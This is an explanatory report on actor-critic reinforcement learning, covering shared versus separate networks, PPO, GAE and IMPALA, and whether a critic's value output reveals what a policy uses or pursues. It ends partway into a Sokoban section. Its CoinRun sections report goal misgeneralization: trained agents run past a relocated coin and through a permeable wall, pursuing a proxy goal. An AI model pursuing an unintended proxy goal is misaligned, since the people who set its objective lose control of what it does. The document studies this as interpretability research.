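# Shared and separate actor and critic networks, and what the critic can reveal about the policy

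## What are an actor and a critic, and what does it mean to read the critic?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent takes in an observation, picks an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network. Its designers choose the reward but not which features of the observation the network learns to rely on, and those features are hard to identify after training.

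Many reinforcement learning agents have two parts. The actor, or policy, turns an observation into probabilities over the available actions. The critic, or value function, predicts how much reward the agent will collect from then on. During training, the critic's predictions help determine which actions to make more likely. After training, the agent needs only the actor to play, but the critic still outputs a prediction for each situation, so people who want to know what an agent has learned often look at the critic. Whether their findings also hold for the actor depends partly on how much of the network the two share.

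### Procgen and CoinRun

Much of the research on this question uses Procgen, a set of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to test whether agents generalise (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). In every game, the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses one of 15 actions. A level is one generated instance of a game, and a whole number called the seed determines its layout and appearance. Researchers can therefore train agents on some seeds and test them on others. The designers recommended training on 200 levels for 25 million steps in the easy setting, and on 500 levels for 200 million steps in the hard setting. Training on the first 200 levels and testing on the full range became common practice, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

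Two hundred levels is a small training set. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all the games, and that closing the gap between training and test scores could take as many as 10,000 levels. An agent can do well on a small set partly by recognising which level it is in, but such level-specific information does not carry over to new levels.

CoinRun, the oldest of the games, is a simple platform game designed by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles in between kill on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, worth 10 points in the Procgen version. Because the coin is always at the far right, "get the coin" and "keep going right" lead to much the same behaviour in training. The Procgen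 designers also trained a policy with its observations masked, to measure how well an agent could score without seeing the game. In CoinRun it scored 5 out of 10, reaching the coin about half the time, so a fair part of the score does not depend on detecting the coin or anything else.

### State, value and advantage

The state, s, is the full situation of the game, and the observation is the part of it that the agent receives. For example, the original CoinRun painted the character's velocity onto the image, but the Procgen version does not, so velocity is part of the state but is missing from any single frame. Most papers write s for both where the difference does not matter.

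A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less: each further step multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1. The value of a state is the return to expect when the current policy does the playing:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here t counts steps from s, rₜ is the reward at step t, and the expectation E averages over the randomness in the game and in the policy's choices. The standard Procgen setting is γ = 0.999. If the agent is certain to collect a coin 100 steps from now, the value of the current frame is 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.05. Under a different policy that dies on the way one time in five, the value of the same frame is about 7.24.

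Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. Suppose the character stands at the edge of a chasm, where jumping has an expected return of 9.2, walking on leads to death and a return of 0, and the policy jumps 98% of the time. The value is then about 9.0, the advantage of jumping about +0.2 and the advantage of walking about −9.0. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe value as an absolute measure of a state and advantage as a relative measure of an action.

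### How the critic trains the actor

Nobody knows the true advantages, so the training algorithm has to estimate them, and this is the critic's job. The usual method is the one from 2015, generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Each δ is the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the present state. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic had predicted. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the sum gives to later steps. With λ = 0, only the immediate step counts, which keeps the noise low but carries the critic's errors into the estimate. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ). That estimate is noisy, but Schulman and colleagues proved that it does not bias the policy's updates, however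 inaccurate the critic is. Subtracting V(sₜ) shifts the score of every action in that state by the same amount, so it cannot favour one action over another.

Procgen agents normally use λ = 0.95, which makes the estimate depend a good deal on the critic. The weights in the sum halve about every 13 steps. CoinRun gives no reward before the coin, so for an action 100 steps earlier, the coin's reward has a weight of about 0.005 in the estimate. Nearly all the rest comes from changes in the critic's output along the way.

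The estimates then go into the actor's training objective. The most common one is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The agent plays for a while with its present policy, and the algorithm makes several passes over the recorded steps, raising the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowering that of the others. Repeated passes over the same data can push the policy too far, and PPO guards against this by watching the ratio ρₜ between the new and the old probability of the action taken:

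L = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ ) ]

A typical ε is 0.2. The objective then stops improving once an action that turned out well is 20% more likely than before, or one that turned out badly is 20% less likely. Taking the minimum means that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with it. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this objective, with GAE and a learned value function, as the starting point to improve on.

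The critic V affects the actor's loss L only through Âₜ, which is one number for each action taken. The critic has its own loss, the squared error of its predictions, and Âₜ does not show which features those predictions came from. One critic might predict well from the position of the coin and another from the colour of the background. If their predictions agreed, the actor would receive the same numbers from both.

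### One trunk or two

That holds for the loss, but the actor and critic may also share layers. We can divide a network into a trunk, the layers that turn an observation into features, and heads, the small final layers that each turn those features into one output, such as action probabilities or a value. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) writes the trunk as a function φ from observations o to features, with a policy head f and a value head v on top. The policy is then f(φ(o)) and the value is v(φ(o)), and the design question is whether both use the same φ.

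In a shared-trunk agent, the actor and the critic share some of their weights. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons for sharing, which are that it saves computation and can improve the features. The drawback is that both losses adjust the shared weights, though the actor and the critic may work best with different features.

A separate-network agent has two trunks that share no weights. Schulman and colleagues trained their robot controllers this way, and *TDHook* (2025), which describes a software library for interpretability, notes that the value network is often independent of the policy where several agents each act on their own. With separate networks, the critic affects the actor's training only through the advantage estimate.

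An intermediate design keeps the two networks separate but deliberately transfers information about value to the policy network. In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) gave the policy network an auxiliary head, an extra output that shapes the features but plays no part in choosing actions. Training this head to predict value puts value-relevant features into the policy's trunk, a step known as value distillation. Raileanu and Fergus also attached an extra head to the policy network, but trained it to predict the advantage.

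### Critic readings

A critic reading is anything measured from the critic: its value output, an attribution of that output to features, or the result of a probe, which is a small model trained to predict some quantity from the features in the critic's trunk. Critic readings are appealing because the critic's output seems easier to interpret than the actor's. For each frame of CoinRun, the actor outputs 15 probabilities. A probability of 0.95 for "right" doesn't show whether the coin, the wall behind it or nothing on the screen is responsible. The critic outputs a single number that rises and falls during the game and looks like a judgement of how good the situation is.

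In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argue that safety requires understanding how an agent perceives its environment. Earlier studies that changed one thing in a state and measured the effect had mostly examined policies. Naderi, Akherati and Chen applied this method to the critic of a PPO agent trained on Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They made four versions of each test state, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The value was highest with both present in 95.61% of cases, which is good evidence that the critic's output does not simply go up whenever a diamond is in view. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 episodes, and the critic's output is not enough to determine why it failed in the rest. The agent may seldom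 have had a diamond within reach, it may have died too early, or its policy may make poor use of what the critic registers.

Another way to read a network is attribution, which shows how parts of the input affect a particular output. *TDHook* applies it to a chess network with a shared trunk, mapping which pieces in a single position raise or lower each head's output. The rook and the bishop raise the output for the best move. The attacking pieces raise the predicted probability of winning, and so does the opponent's queen, which a knight can capture.

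Someone who reports a critic reading as a finding about the agent may be making any of three claims about the policy:

1. **Present:** the policy's network contains the feature, so that a probe could recover it from the policy's trunk.
2. **Used:** the policy's action probabilities depend on the feature, so that changing it inside the network would change them.
3. **Pursued:** the policy steers towards the states that the critic scores highly.

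The weakest claim is that the policy's network contains a feature, and probing the critic's trunk supports even this only if the actor and critic share that trunk. If their networks are separate, the probe doesn't show whether the policy's network contains the feature at all.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why a successful probe does not show use. Later layers may never read the information, which can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may have detected something correlated with the feature or, if it is flexible enough, fitted noise. To show use, an experimenter has to remove the feature from the network's activations, or replace it with the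 version from another input, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues point out that removal gives better evidence of use than of non-use. A changed output is evidence that the network uses the feature, provided that the removal did not damage other features, but an unchanged output does not prove that the feature is unused, since the network may hold the same information elsewhere. For an actor-critic agent, the output to check is the action probabilities. If removing a feature changes only the value, the critic uses it.

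A high value partly reflects the policy's habits and doesn't by itself show what the policy is pursuing, because V(s) forecasts reward under the current policy. A frame with the coin one step away scores high because this policy, from there, nearly always touches the coin. If the policy only ever walked left and so never reached the coin, the correct value of the same frame would be zero. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the critic, which tracks the policy as it changes, with the reward model common in language-model training, a scoring network that stays fixed throughout.

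There is some reason to say that the actor pursues what the critic values, though, because training pushes it towards states that the critic scores highly. The advantage estimate favours steps that raise the critic's output, and for most of a CoinRun level it consists of little else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) similarly describes the actor as learning to optimise the critic's approximate value function. But training applies this pressure only in the situations that come up there, and any rule that produces the right moves in those situations will satisfy it, including "keep going right". The critic stops influencing the actor once training ends, and Langosco and colleagues found that in altered CoinRun levels the actor's behaviour diverged from what the critic valued.

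## How do shared-trunk PPO and IMPALA agents train one set of features for two jobs?

A shared trunk gives the critic a second way to affect the actor, besides the advantage estimates, because training the critic to reduce its prediction errors also changes the layers that the policy's output depends on. Both PPO on Atari games and IMPALA, a large-scale system described below, took this layout from A3C, an agent that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A3C's image network ends in two output layers, one for the action probabilities and one for the value, which share every layer before them. The paper's equations give the policy and the value separate parameters for generality, but Mnih and colleagues say they always shared some in practice.

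### The joint loss

PPO with a shared trunk maximises a single objective with three terms:

J = L − c₁ E[ (V(sₜ) − V̂ₜ)² ] + c₂ E[ S(π(· | sₜ)) ]

The first term, L, is PPO's clipped objective for the policy. The middle term is the critic's squared error. Its target, V̂ₜ, is normally the critic's earlier prediction plus the advantage estimate Âₜ, so Âₜ helps train both heads. The last term is a bonus for entropy, S, which is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Mnih and colleagues found that rewarding entropy improved exploration by discouraging the policy from settling too early on one way of playing.

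The coefficients c₁ and c₂ weight the critic's error and the entropy bonus. On Atari games, Schulman and colleagues used c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.01. c₁ was irrelevant for their robot controllers, which had separate networks.

To see what the sum does to a shared trunk, call the trunk's weights η. Training changes them in the direction of the gradient of J:

∇J = ∇L + c₂ ∇E[S] − c₁ ∇E[ (V(sₜ) − V̂ₜ)² ], with every gradient taken with respect to η

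The first two terms come from the policy and the third from the critic. The policy head's weights receive gradients only from the first two terms and the value head's weights only from the third, but the trunk receives gradients from the weighted sum of all three.

Each loss reaches the trunk through its own head. Suppose the value head is linear, so that it outputs a weighted sum of the features, with weight vⱼ on feature zⱼ. For a single step, the critic's term then pushes zⱼ by −2c₁(V − V̂)vⱼ. This push grows with the prediction error and with the size of the weight, and it is zero if the weight is zero. The policy's gradient reaches the features in the same way, through the policy head's weights. A feature can therefore be learned almost entirely from one of the two losses.

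### Weights, passes and interference

The value coefficient c₁ determines how much the critic's errors shape the trunk compared with the policy's objective. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, includes this coefficient as a setting only for shared networks. The effect of c₁ also depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward is ten times larger, the advantages and the policy term L grow tenfold but the squared value error grows a hundredfold, so the same c₁ gives the critic ten times as much relative influence. Cobbe and colleagues limited this problem in their Procgen experiments by rescaling rewards so that returns had a variance of about 1.

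According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

The two jobs also use the same data and, in practice, make the same number of passes over it. In the Atari experiments, PPO ran eight copies of a game for 128 steps each, split the 1,024 steps into four parts and went through them all three times. Each of the 12 updates adjusted the policy and the value estimate together. Cobbe and colleagues tried one to six passes for PPO on Procgen and found that three worked best, though their work on phasic policy gradient suggests that the extra passes helped mainly by training the critic.

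Even with a well-chosen coefficient, the policy and critic gradients can conflict. In some frame, the policy's gradient may push a feature up while the critic's pushes it down, and the larger gradient then determines which way the feature moves. Garcin and colleagues argue that a single trunk generally can't be optimal for both jobs.

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, showed how much the critic's gradient can change the policy's features. They trained PPO agents with separate actor and critic networks, then with all layers shared except the outputs. They measured the rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. Sharing lowered the rank. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, two Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank stayed low but workable, and performance collapsed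 in fewer runs than with separate networks. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the rank collapsed completely and performance collapsed with it. When the rank collapses, the features hardly differ between states, so the policy gives nearly the same action probabilities in every state.

Moalla and colleagues then returned to Phoenix and hid each reward from the agent with a probability of 90%. Sharing had helped when all the rewards were visible, but now it was harmful. Because the game was unchanged, this is good evidence that the scarcity of rewards made the difference. They warn that the pattern may not hold across different families of tasks, so we can't use it to predict what happens in CoinRun. The experiment does show that a critic's training can improve or ruin the features available to the policy. However, rank is only the number of directions in the features, so we can't use it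 to identify which directions the policy head uses.

Designers can also share the features without sharing the gradients. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a navigation agent for unlit industrial sites, built on a large model that processes sound and depth data. Its value head receives the same features as its action head, but the value loss is blocked from changing the trunk. The stated reason is interference, particularly early in training, when the critic is still adapting to the scale of the returns. The last term of the trunk's gradient is then zero, so the value head must use features that this loss did not train, though it may still rely on some that the action head does not use.

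Sharing a trunk can save a lot of computation. *ADAPT* avoids separate networks because they would duplicate the part of the model that takes the most computation. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two designs in two-player games, using a critic that scores each action. After 200 million evaluations, the version with separate networks won 61% of its games and the shared-trunk version won 53%. By 800 million, both won 89%. But separate networks need about twice as much computation per evaluation. With the computation they used for 200 million evaluations, the shared version could run 400 million and win 80%. A third version used a single output for both the policy and the action values and never won more than 3%, so in this experiment the two jobs needed separate heads even though they could share a trunk.

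### How IMPALA trains

IMPALA is a system for training one agent on many machines at once, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) presented in *IMPALA*. They call the processes that play the game "actors", but "workers" is clearer here, since in this report the actor is the policy. Training works as follows:

1. A worker copies the latest policy from the learner, the central process that does the training.
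2. The worker plays a fixed number of steps with that copy, 100 in the experiments on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments.
3. It puts the observations, actions and rewards in a queue for the learner, along with the probabilities that its copy gave to the actions.
4. The learner combines the recordings of many workers into a batch and updates the trunk and both heads.

The system is fast because no worker has to wait for the others. With 500 processors for the workers and one graphics processor for the learner, it handled 250,000 frames per second, more than 30 times as many as A3C on a single machine.

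The drawback is policy lag. By the time a recording reaches the learner, the learner's policy π may be several updates ahead of the worker's policy μ that produced it. The recorded rewards then show how well μ did, while the learner needs to know about π. IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace, which computes a new target for the critic at each step:

vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜδₜ + γcₜρₜ₊₁δₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜcₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂δₜ₊₂ + …

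The sum runs to the end of the recording. Each δ is the same quantity as in GAE. The weights ρ and c both come from the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the recorded action, with a cap on each:

ρₜ = min( ρ̄, π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ) ) and cₜ = min( c̄, π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ) )

Suppose the worker jumped when its policy gave jumping a probability of 0.5, and the learner's policy now gives it 0.1. The ratio is 0.2, so this step's term is multiplied by 0.2, and so are the later terms, because they contain cₜ. If the learner's policy gives jumping 0.8 instead, the ratio is 1.6, but Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1, so the step gets a weight of 1. When the two policies are identical, all the weights are 1, and the target is the sum of the discounted rewards in the recording and the discounted prediction for its final state.

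Lowering the cap c̄ reduces noise and affects how fast the critic learns, while the cap ρ̄ affects what it learns. Espeholt and colleagues proved that with a finite ρ̄, a critic able to represent any value function exactly converges to the value of a policy between μ and π. With ρ̄ = 1, that policy takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each action and rescales them to add up to 1. If the worker jumps or walks with probability 0.5 each, and the learner jumps with probability 0.8 and walks with probability 0.2, the critic learns the value of a policy that jumps about 71% of the time. During training, an IMPALA critic therefore estimates the value of a policy slightly behind the one that shares its trunk, though the gap closes as the policy stops changing.

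V-trace did better than no correction on each of five DeepMind Lab tasks. The largest relative gain was in a laser-tag game, where the average final return rose from 5.0 to 31.3.

The actor's advantage estimate is rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ), again multiplied by ρₜ. The learner sums the gradients of the policy term, the squared value error and an entropy bonus, each weighted by its own coefficient, so the trunk receives the same kind of weighted sum as in PPO. The coefficient for the value error was 0.5 in the DeepMind Lab experiments.

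The equations in the IMPALA paper, like those in the A3C paper, give the policy and the value separate parameters, so we need the description of the network to see where they branch. In the DeepMind Lab agents, the image layers feed into an LSTM, a layer that carries information over from earlier frames. The policy and the value branch after the LSTM, at the output layer, so they share the agent's memory as well as its image layers. The Atari agents had no LSTM, and the smaller of their two networks was equivalent to A3C's, in which only the outputs are separate.

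### The other meaning of IMPALA

The name IMPALA also refers to the larger of two image networks that Espeholt and colleagues tested with their system. It has 15 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. On 57 Atari games, scored so that human performance is 100%, replacing the smaller network with the larger one raised IMPALA's average from 466% to 958%. It also raised A3C's average from 286% to 504%, so the network was useful without the rest of the system, and other researchers adopted it for their own algorithms. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, call it the de facto encoder and use it for PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games, with the actor and critic sharing it. An "IMPALA agent" in a Procgen paper may therefore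 be a PPO agent that doesn't use V-trace or a queue of recordings.

*Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as three blocks of convolutional layers, with 16, 32 and 32 channels, followed by a final shared layer that condenses their output into 256 numbers. The policy head and the value head both compute their outputs from these numbers. For a Procgen image, the network has 626,256 parameters, 84% of them in the final shared layer. With 15 actions and one value, the two heads have only 4,112, so more than 99% of the parameters are in the trunk, where the policy and value gradients mix. *Impoola* still has the actor and critic share everything up to the heads, but it averages each channel over the whole image before the final shared layer. In the largest version tested, this improved scores on new levels by 17% with 35% fewer parameters.

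### A worked example

Since the two heads have so little of the network to themselves, it is tempting to assume that they must rely on the same features. A small invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose the trunk of a CoinRun agent outputs three features, each either 0 or 1:

- r: the path to the right is free
- w: the wall at the end of the level is visible
- b: the background has a certain colour

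To keep things simple, the agent can only go left or right. The policy head computes a logit, a score that the standard logistic function turns into the probability of going right, and the value head computes the value:

logit = 3r + w

V = 2 + 6w + b

Such an agent would be reasonable. The coin is by the end wall, so when the wall is visible, the reward is near and the value should be much higher. But going right is correct whether or not the wall is visible, so w is of little use to the policy. Similarly, the background colour may help the critic recognise certain training levels as easy, but it doesn't affect which way the agent should go.

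We can remove one feature at a time by setting it to zero, starting from a frame in which all three are 1. The last column is for a second agent with the same trunk and value head but a policy logit of only 3r.

| Feature removed | Value | Probability of right, logit 3r + w | Probability of right, logit 3r |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| r | 9 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| w | 3 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
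| b | 8 | 0.982 | 0.953 |

Removing w cuts the value by 6, but it lowers the first agent's probability of going right only from 0.982 to 0.953 and doesn't change the second agent's. Removing r doesn't change the value, though r is the feature that matters most to both policies. Someone who looked only at the critic would conclude that the agent relies mainly on the end wall and a little on the background, and would miss the free path.

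The first policy responds little to w partly because it was already confident. If the path is blocked (r = 0), removing w lowers the probability of going right from 0.731 to 0.5, while the value still falls by 6. How much a feature matters to the policy can vary from frame to frame, and here the critic's response doesn't reveal that variation.

The joint loss does not correct the mismatch. Suppose the first agent, in the same frame and with c₁ = 0.5, goes right, the advantage estimate is +1 and the critic's prediction is 1 too high. Leaving out the entropy bonus, the policy term pushes r up by 0.054 and w up by 0.018, while the value term pushes w down by 6 and b down by 1. The critic's influence on w is more than 300 times the policy's, and only the value term changes b. For the second agent, the policy term doesn't affect w either. The trunk will keep refining both features for the critic,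 and the policy head can ignore them.

The same is possible in a real Procgen agent, whose trunk outputs 256 numbers. Its policy head computes 15 logits, but the action probabilities depend only on the differences between them, at most 14 of which are independent. The trunk's output can therefore change in at least 242 independent directions without affecting the action probabilities. The value depends on a single direction, which may lie wholly or partly among those 242, so the critic can use features that the policy head ignores. Training may well lead the policy head to use some of the features the critic has brought into the trunk, especially those that help tell good actions from bad ones, but only an experiment on the trained agent can show how much it uses them.

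## Does the value head of a shared-trunk agent point to features the policy uses?

The value head sometimes points to features the policy uses. Several groups have compared what a trained agent's critic responds to with how the agent behaves. The most detailed work covers agents for CoinRun and for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In one case, researchers used the critic to find features the policy depended on, but in another, relying on the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

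### Blinding a CoinRun agent to buzzsaws

In 2020, interpretability researchers trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about two billion steps, generating new levels throughout. They simplified the IMPALA image network to five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The value and policy heads shared all seven layers and had separate weights only in the final layer, which turned the last 512 features into one value and nine action scores. Since the coin is the only reward, the researchers treated the value as the discounted probability of finishing the level and reported it as a percentage.

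To find out what the value depended on, they studied the third convolutional layer, where the features responded to recognisable objects. Let a be the activations of this layer and F the rest of the network up to the value, so that V = F(a). The researchers used integrated gradients, a form of attribution that scales the activations up from zero to their actual size and adds up what each one contributes to the value along the way:

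attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each activation by its own entry in the integral. The attributions add up to V − F(0), the difference between the value of this frame and the value the network would output if every activation in the layer were zero.

One frame gives thousands of attributions. To make sense of them, the researchers collected the attributions from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a large table of numbers as mixtures of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was close to a single channel of the layer. They labelled the patterns by looking at the image patches that activated them most, and found patterns for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Because this procedure picks out features that the critic responds to, it could easily miss a feature that only the policy uses.

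The next step was to remove a feature and watch the agent play. If v is the direction of the pattern in the layer's activations, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

deletes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The researchers built P into the weights of the following layer. The network had no residual connections, so no later layer could receive the feature by another route, and both heads lost it. They tested each edited agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what had killed it:

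| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw 34 times as common and left other causes of failure about as rare as before. If the edit had simply damaged the network, those other failures should have become more common too. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies made deaths from those enemies 29 times as common. Deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These results are strong evidence that the policy uses both features, which the researchers had found through the critic.

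However, the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate to 32.20%, so the edit had about 39% of the effect of true blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore also detect buzzsaws in ways that the attribution had not revealed.

Both of the removed features were also hazards. A buzzsaw ahead lowers the chance of finishing the level and changes which move is best, so we expect the critic and the policy to need it equally. The harder cases are features like the end wall in the three-feature example, which matter a lot to the value but little to the choice of action. The coin feature might have been such a case, but the researchers did not remove it.

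They found moments when the value changed and the behaviour did not by looking for steps with extreme advantage estimates. At one step, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another, it dropped from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did, so a jump in the value doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. This is weak evidence about the policy, however, since its action probabilities may have shifted for a frame without changing the course of the game.

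The results also depended on the number of training levels. In an agent trained on only 100 levels, the same tools showed that the value rose smoothly during play, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps remained in each level. The features behind the value picked out irrelevant background objects. This agent finished nearly all its training levels but only 62% to 64% of new ones, depending on the training run. Its policy must therefore have relied on something specific to the training levels, but not necessarily on the background objects that the critic used, because a policy can memorise when to jump without encoding how much time is left. The critic analysis supports only the claim that the background features are present in the shared trunk.

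### The coin and the end wall

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin and the end wall come into view together, so it's hard to tell which of them a critic relies on. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level appears. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Its predictions would be equally good either way, but attribution would credit the coin and the wall very differently. The 2020 researchers suggested that this was why some of their attributions had the wrong sign.

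Moving the coin separates the two. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The actor and critic shared a convolutional trunk. The agent usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The 2020 agent did the same in such levels, even though attribution in ordinary levels had shown that the coin raised the agent's value estimate. Concluding from this attribution that the agent was pursuing the coin would have been a mistake.

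Langosco and colleagues then compared the output of their own agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped how sensitive the value was to each pixel. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but it was unclear from them whether the coin mattered a little.

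To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, they made levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. In a typical run, the value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. If the agent had been seeking the states that the critic scored highest, it should have stayed there or come back after passing through. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

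Langosco and colleagues concluded that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, goals that matched the intended one in training but not elsewhere. In their account, the critic's proxy was "move to the wall" and the actor's was "move right", which they called a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attributed the difference to inductive biases, a learner's tendencies to favor one rule over another when both fit the training data.

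A good objection to this conclusion is that a critic's forecast is not a goal. In training, the coin was next to the wall, and touching the coin ended the episode. The critic was therefore never trained on states beyond the wall, and its output there need not be correct.

The critic's estimates also never gave the agent a reason to stop at the wall. Suppose the agent is one step from the coin and the critic predicts 9.9. Stepping right earns 10 points and ends the episode, so δ = 10 − 9.9 = +0.1. Standing still earns nothing and leaves the agent in the same state, so δ = 0.999 × 9.9 − 9.9, or about −0.01. Training therefore favoured stepping right where the value was highest. That high value depended on the agent stepping right, and the agent made the same move when it walked into the permeable wall.

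The objection undermines the idea that the critic had a goal that conflicted with the actor's. The same results could have come from an actor that had learned to go right and a critic that predicted the actor's rewards well in ordinary levels and badly in strange ones. The claim about different inductive biases is also hard to establish from these results, because the actor and critic already had different jobs.

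But the comparison of the 950 images is still direct evidence that the critic's output depended far more on signs of the end of the level than on the coin. The critic was also a poor guide to where the policy would go in an unfamiliar situation, since the policy kept moving right as the value fell. That is enough to reject the claim that this policy pursued whatever its critic scored highly, even though the two shared a trunk.

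The agent's passage through the permeable wall doesn't show whether the policy used the wall feature at all. Even if seeing the wall had made the agent slightly more likely to move right, it would still have gone through every time. To find out, someone would have to remove the wall feature from the trunk and measure the action probabilities.

There is some evidence that the policy used the coin more than the critic did. Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would miss a randomly placed coin that it could not see, since it could still hit the coin by accident. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this estimate. Their policies probably responded to the coin a little. The coin had no discernible effect on the critic's output, so someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the coin didn't matter.

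The 2020 agent's critic responds to the coin in ordinary levels, but when researchers applied the attribution tools in altered levels, where the coin had been moved, the coin mostly no longer received positive attribution. The lower layers may have stopped detecting the coin, in which case the feature was missing from the trunk and the policy could not use it either. Alternatively, the lower layers may still have detected the coin, but the upper layers gave it less weight in computing the value. Those upper layers include shared ones as well as the value head, so the policy might or might not have been affected. The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. Measuring how strongly the coin feature activates in altered levels would help distinguish them.

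The comparison also had two problems. The altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the velocity display the agent was trained with, so the coin's position was not the only change. The researchers also used the altered levels to choose which patterns to display, so a weaker coin pattern might have been left out while still having some effect on the value.

Claims about what a policy pursues are easier to test on the policy itself, and two experiments did this without needing to read a critic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored trained policies on a proxy goal in levels where it differed from the true goal, without using the proxy as a reward in training. Policies that did badly on the true goal could still pursue the proxy, which shows that their failures were not mainly due to incompetence. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving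 policy network* intervened inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Changing the agent's activations as it ran could often steer it towards a chosen place, although some places were harder than others.

### The critic and the plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets inside a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong move can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent on this game for two billion steps with IMPALA. Its network has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer keeps separate activations for each square of the grid. A shared layer then condenses the activations into 256 features, which the policy head and the value head both take as input.

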